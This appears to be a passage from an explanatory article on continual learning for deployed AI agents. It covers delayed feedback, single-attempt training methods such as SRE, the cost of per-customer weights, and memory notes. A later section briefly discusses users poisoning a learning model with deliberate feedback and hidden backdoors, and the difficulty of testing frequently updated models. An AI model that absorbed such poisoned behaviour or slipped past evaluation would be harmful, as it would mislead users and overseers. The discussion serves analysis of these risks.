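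Later outcomes are better evidence of quality, but they have more causes. Suppose an agent helps to plan a product and sales rise six months later. Prices, competitors and the sales staff will also have affected sales. Averaging out these influences takes many comparable cases, as it does in training, but no two companies' cases are quite comparable. Dong and colleagues, whose system follows software work over minutes or hours, similarly expect that identifying which suggestion helped will become a serious credit assignment problem over days or weeks.

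Slow feedback also arrives after the model has changed. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, well within its five-hour update cycle. If the outcome took 30 days and Cursor kept updating at the same rate, the model would have received 144 updates, while developers normally accept a lag of about eight. To stay within eight, Cursor would have to wait nearly four days between updates. Using customers' work removes the cost of generating long episodes but doesn't shorten the wait for each result.

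A critic could estimate the outcome before it is known. Silver and Sutton expect new methods for learning such estimates from unfinished streams. The estimates would have the same biases as in ordinary training, but there would be fewer completed cases to correct them.

### Learning from a single attempt

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a customer's task normally happens only once. Cursor's Tab model can learn without this comparison because it receives millions of similar requests and showing no suggestion always gets a reward of zero. Agents' tasks vary more, so a bad result may only mean that the task was hard.

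The simplest alternative is to compare each result with the average over a batch of different tasks, as REINFORCE++ does. A critic, as in SAO, can also adjust for how hard each task is. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that this worked particularly well in a simulated online setting where the environment kept changing.

Written feedback can provide a more precise signal. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one bad step among hundreds. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainer inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake and computes the model's probabilities with that hint. The trainer then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Cursor used this method in its training runs, but it could also suit deployment because it needs only one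 attempt. Someone or something still has to find the mistake and write the hint.

Patel favours a broader version, on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the trainer teaches the original model to act as it would with everything from that session in its context. He imagines an agent working for a week and then getting a thumbs up or down. That rating provides at most one bit of information, so nearly all of the lesson has to come from what the model worked out during the session. If the model drew the wrong conclusion from a project that happened to succeed, training would make the error permanent.

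*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also avoids numerical rewards. It extracts lessons from the text that users' environments return, such as error messages, and trains them into the model's weights.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on two streams of tasks, one of office work and one of AI research. The agent made one live attempt at each task and received one score with comments from a simulated user. In the paper's own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), the agent then makes seven more attempts, starting from a saved copy of the original files. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme based on the live attempt and the user's feedback, and uses it to grade the extra attempts. The agent learns by comparing these extra attempts with each other, as in GRPO.

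| Method | What it changes | Gain during research tasks | Gain during office tasks | Score on new research tasks | Score on new office tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | nothing | 0 | 0 | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | written skills | −1.1 | −6.5 | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | stored examples | +2.5 | +0.9 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | weights, from live attempts | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
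| SRE | weights, from extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Tan and colleagues also show that making several attempts and choosing the one the agent itself grades highest beats making one attempt if the expected improvement is more than twice the largest grading error. For example, if one attempt averages 40 points and the best of seven averages 60, grading errors of just under 10 points are tolerable. An error that shifts every grade equally doesn't affect which attempt is chosen.

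However, SRE loses much of the saving that made deployment attractive, because seven extra attempts at $251 each would cost the developer $1,757 per task. The trainer also needs a copy of the customer's files and can't replay work that involved negotiating with other people. These results come from a small model with simulated feedback, so they are only early evidence about large agents doing long projects.

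### How much one customer can teach a model

Patel points out that successful online systems have learned the same skill from millions of users. He thinks current training methods need too many examples to learn one company's habits from that company's work alone. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agrees that models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but he thinks both are differences of degree that are already shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo expects developers to start with a cruder method, adding a round of training on recent work every week and eventually every day. In 2025 he gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032.

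Keeping separate weights for each customer would also be expensive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when one set of weights produces more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company might generate that much work, but serving one person their own version could take over 100 times as much computation per token.

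### Privacy, manipulation and testing

Many customers will not want a developer to train on their work. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to those who agree, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. Training data would then come mainly from customers whose work is less sensitive, who may not be doing the most valuable long projects. Nathan Lambert worries more about individual users. In Interconnects, he compares a model that keeps learning from its user to TikTok's feeds, and argues that such a powerful system could become dangerous in more personal conversations.

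Users could also teach a model bad behaviour on purpose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that people could easily make a model racist if it updated on all their feedback, and Patel raises the possibility of hidden backdoors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, SRE still beat the untrained model after 20 updates when 80% of the feedback was misleading. That is encouraging about careless users, but attackers coordinating to teach one behaviour would be a different problem.

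A model that changes every five hours has about 34 versions a week, and testing each one thoroughly would be difficult because small changes take a lot of data to detect. If half of an agent's edits normally stay in the code, confirming a 2.28% relative improvement takes roughly 30,000 edits from each version. Cursor can collect that many edits quickly, but no developer could collect 30,000 month-long projects for every version.

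Developers can also easily miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the one before it. A loss of 0.1% per update would be too small to notice but would add up to 13% over 144 updates. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, provided the tests covered the ability that was getting worse. Tan and colleagues found almost no change in general ability after training on their tasks. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the tendency of networks to forget old skills is "totally curable".

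Safety methods would also have to change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that stays the same. Patel suggests that governments should inspect developers monthly or quarterly instead of relying on one test before release. He also expects pressure to release models sooner, since developers would get no customer data during internal testing.

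### Memory files and notes

An agent can also carry experience from one task to the next without any change to its weights. It writes what it learned to a file, and the system puts the relevant notes into its context next time. This works after a single example, and a user can read, correct or delete the notes. Lambert thinks memory features like this, which let a model look up past corrections, could provide much of the benefit of continual learning with less risk.

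Patel doubts that notes can convey skills that people learn through practice. He also describes working hard on an improvement with Claude Code, which later undid it because its summary left out the reason for the change. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, where the agent will see it before changing anything. That would probably work for a specific decision, but it is harder to write down an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

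Models also have to use notes well. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, written skills made the agent worse during both streams of tasks, partly because the small model often didn't read them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the opposite fault in Kimi K2.5, which treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant. It reports that newer models do better and predicts further gains if developers train for this explicitly. Such training might not need long episodes. A trainer could give an agent two short tasks in a row and reward it for using what it learned in the first to complete the second.
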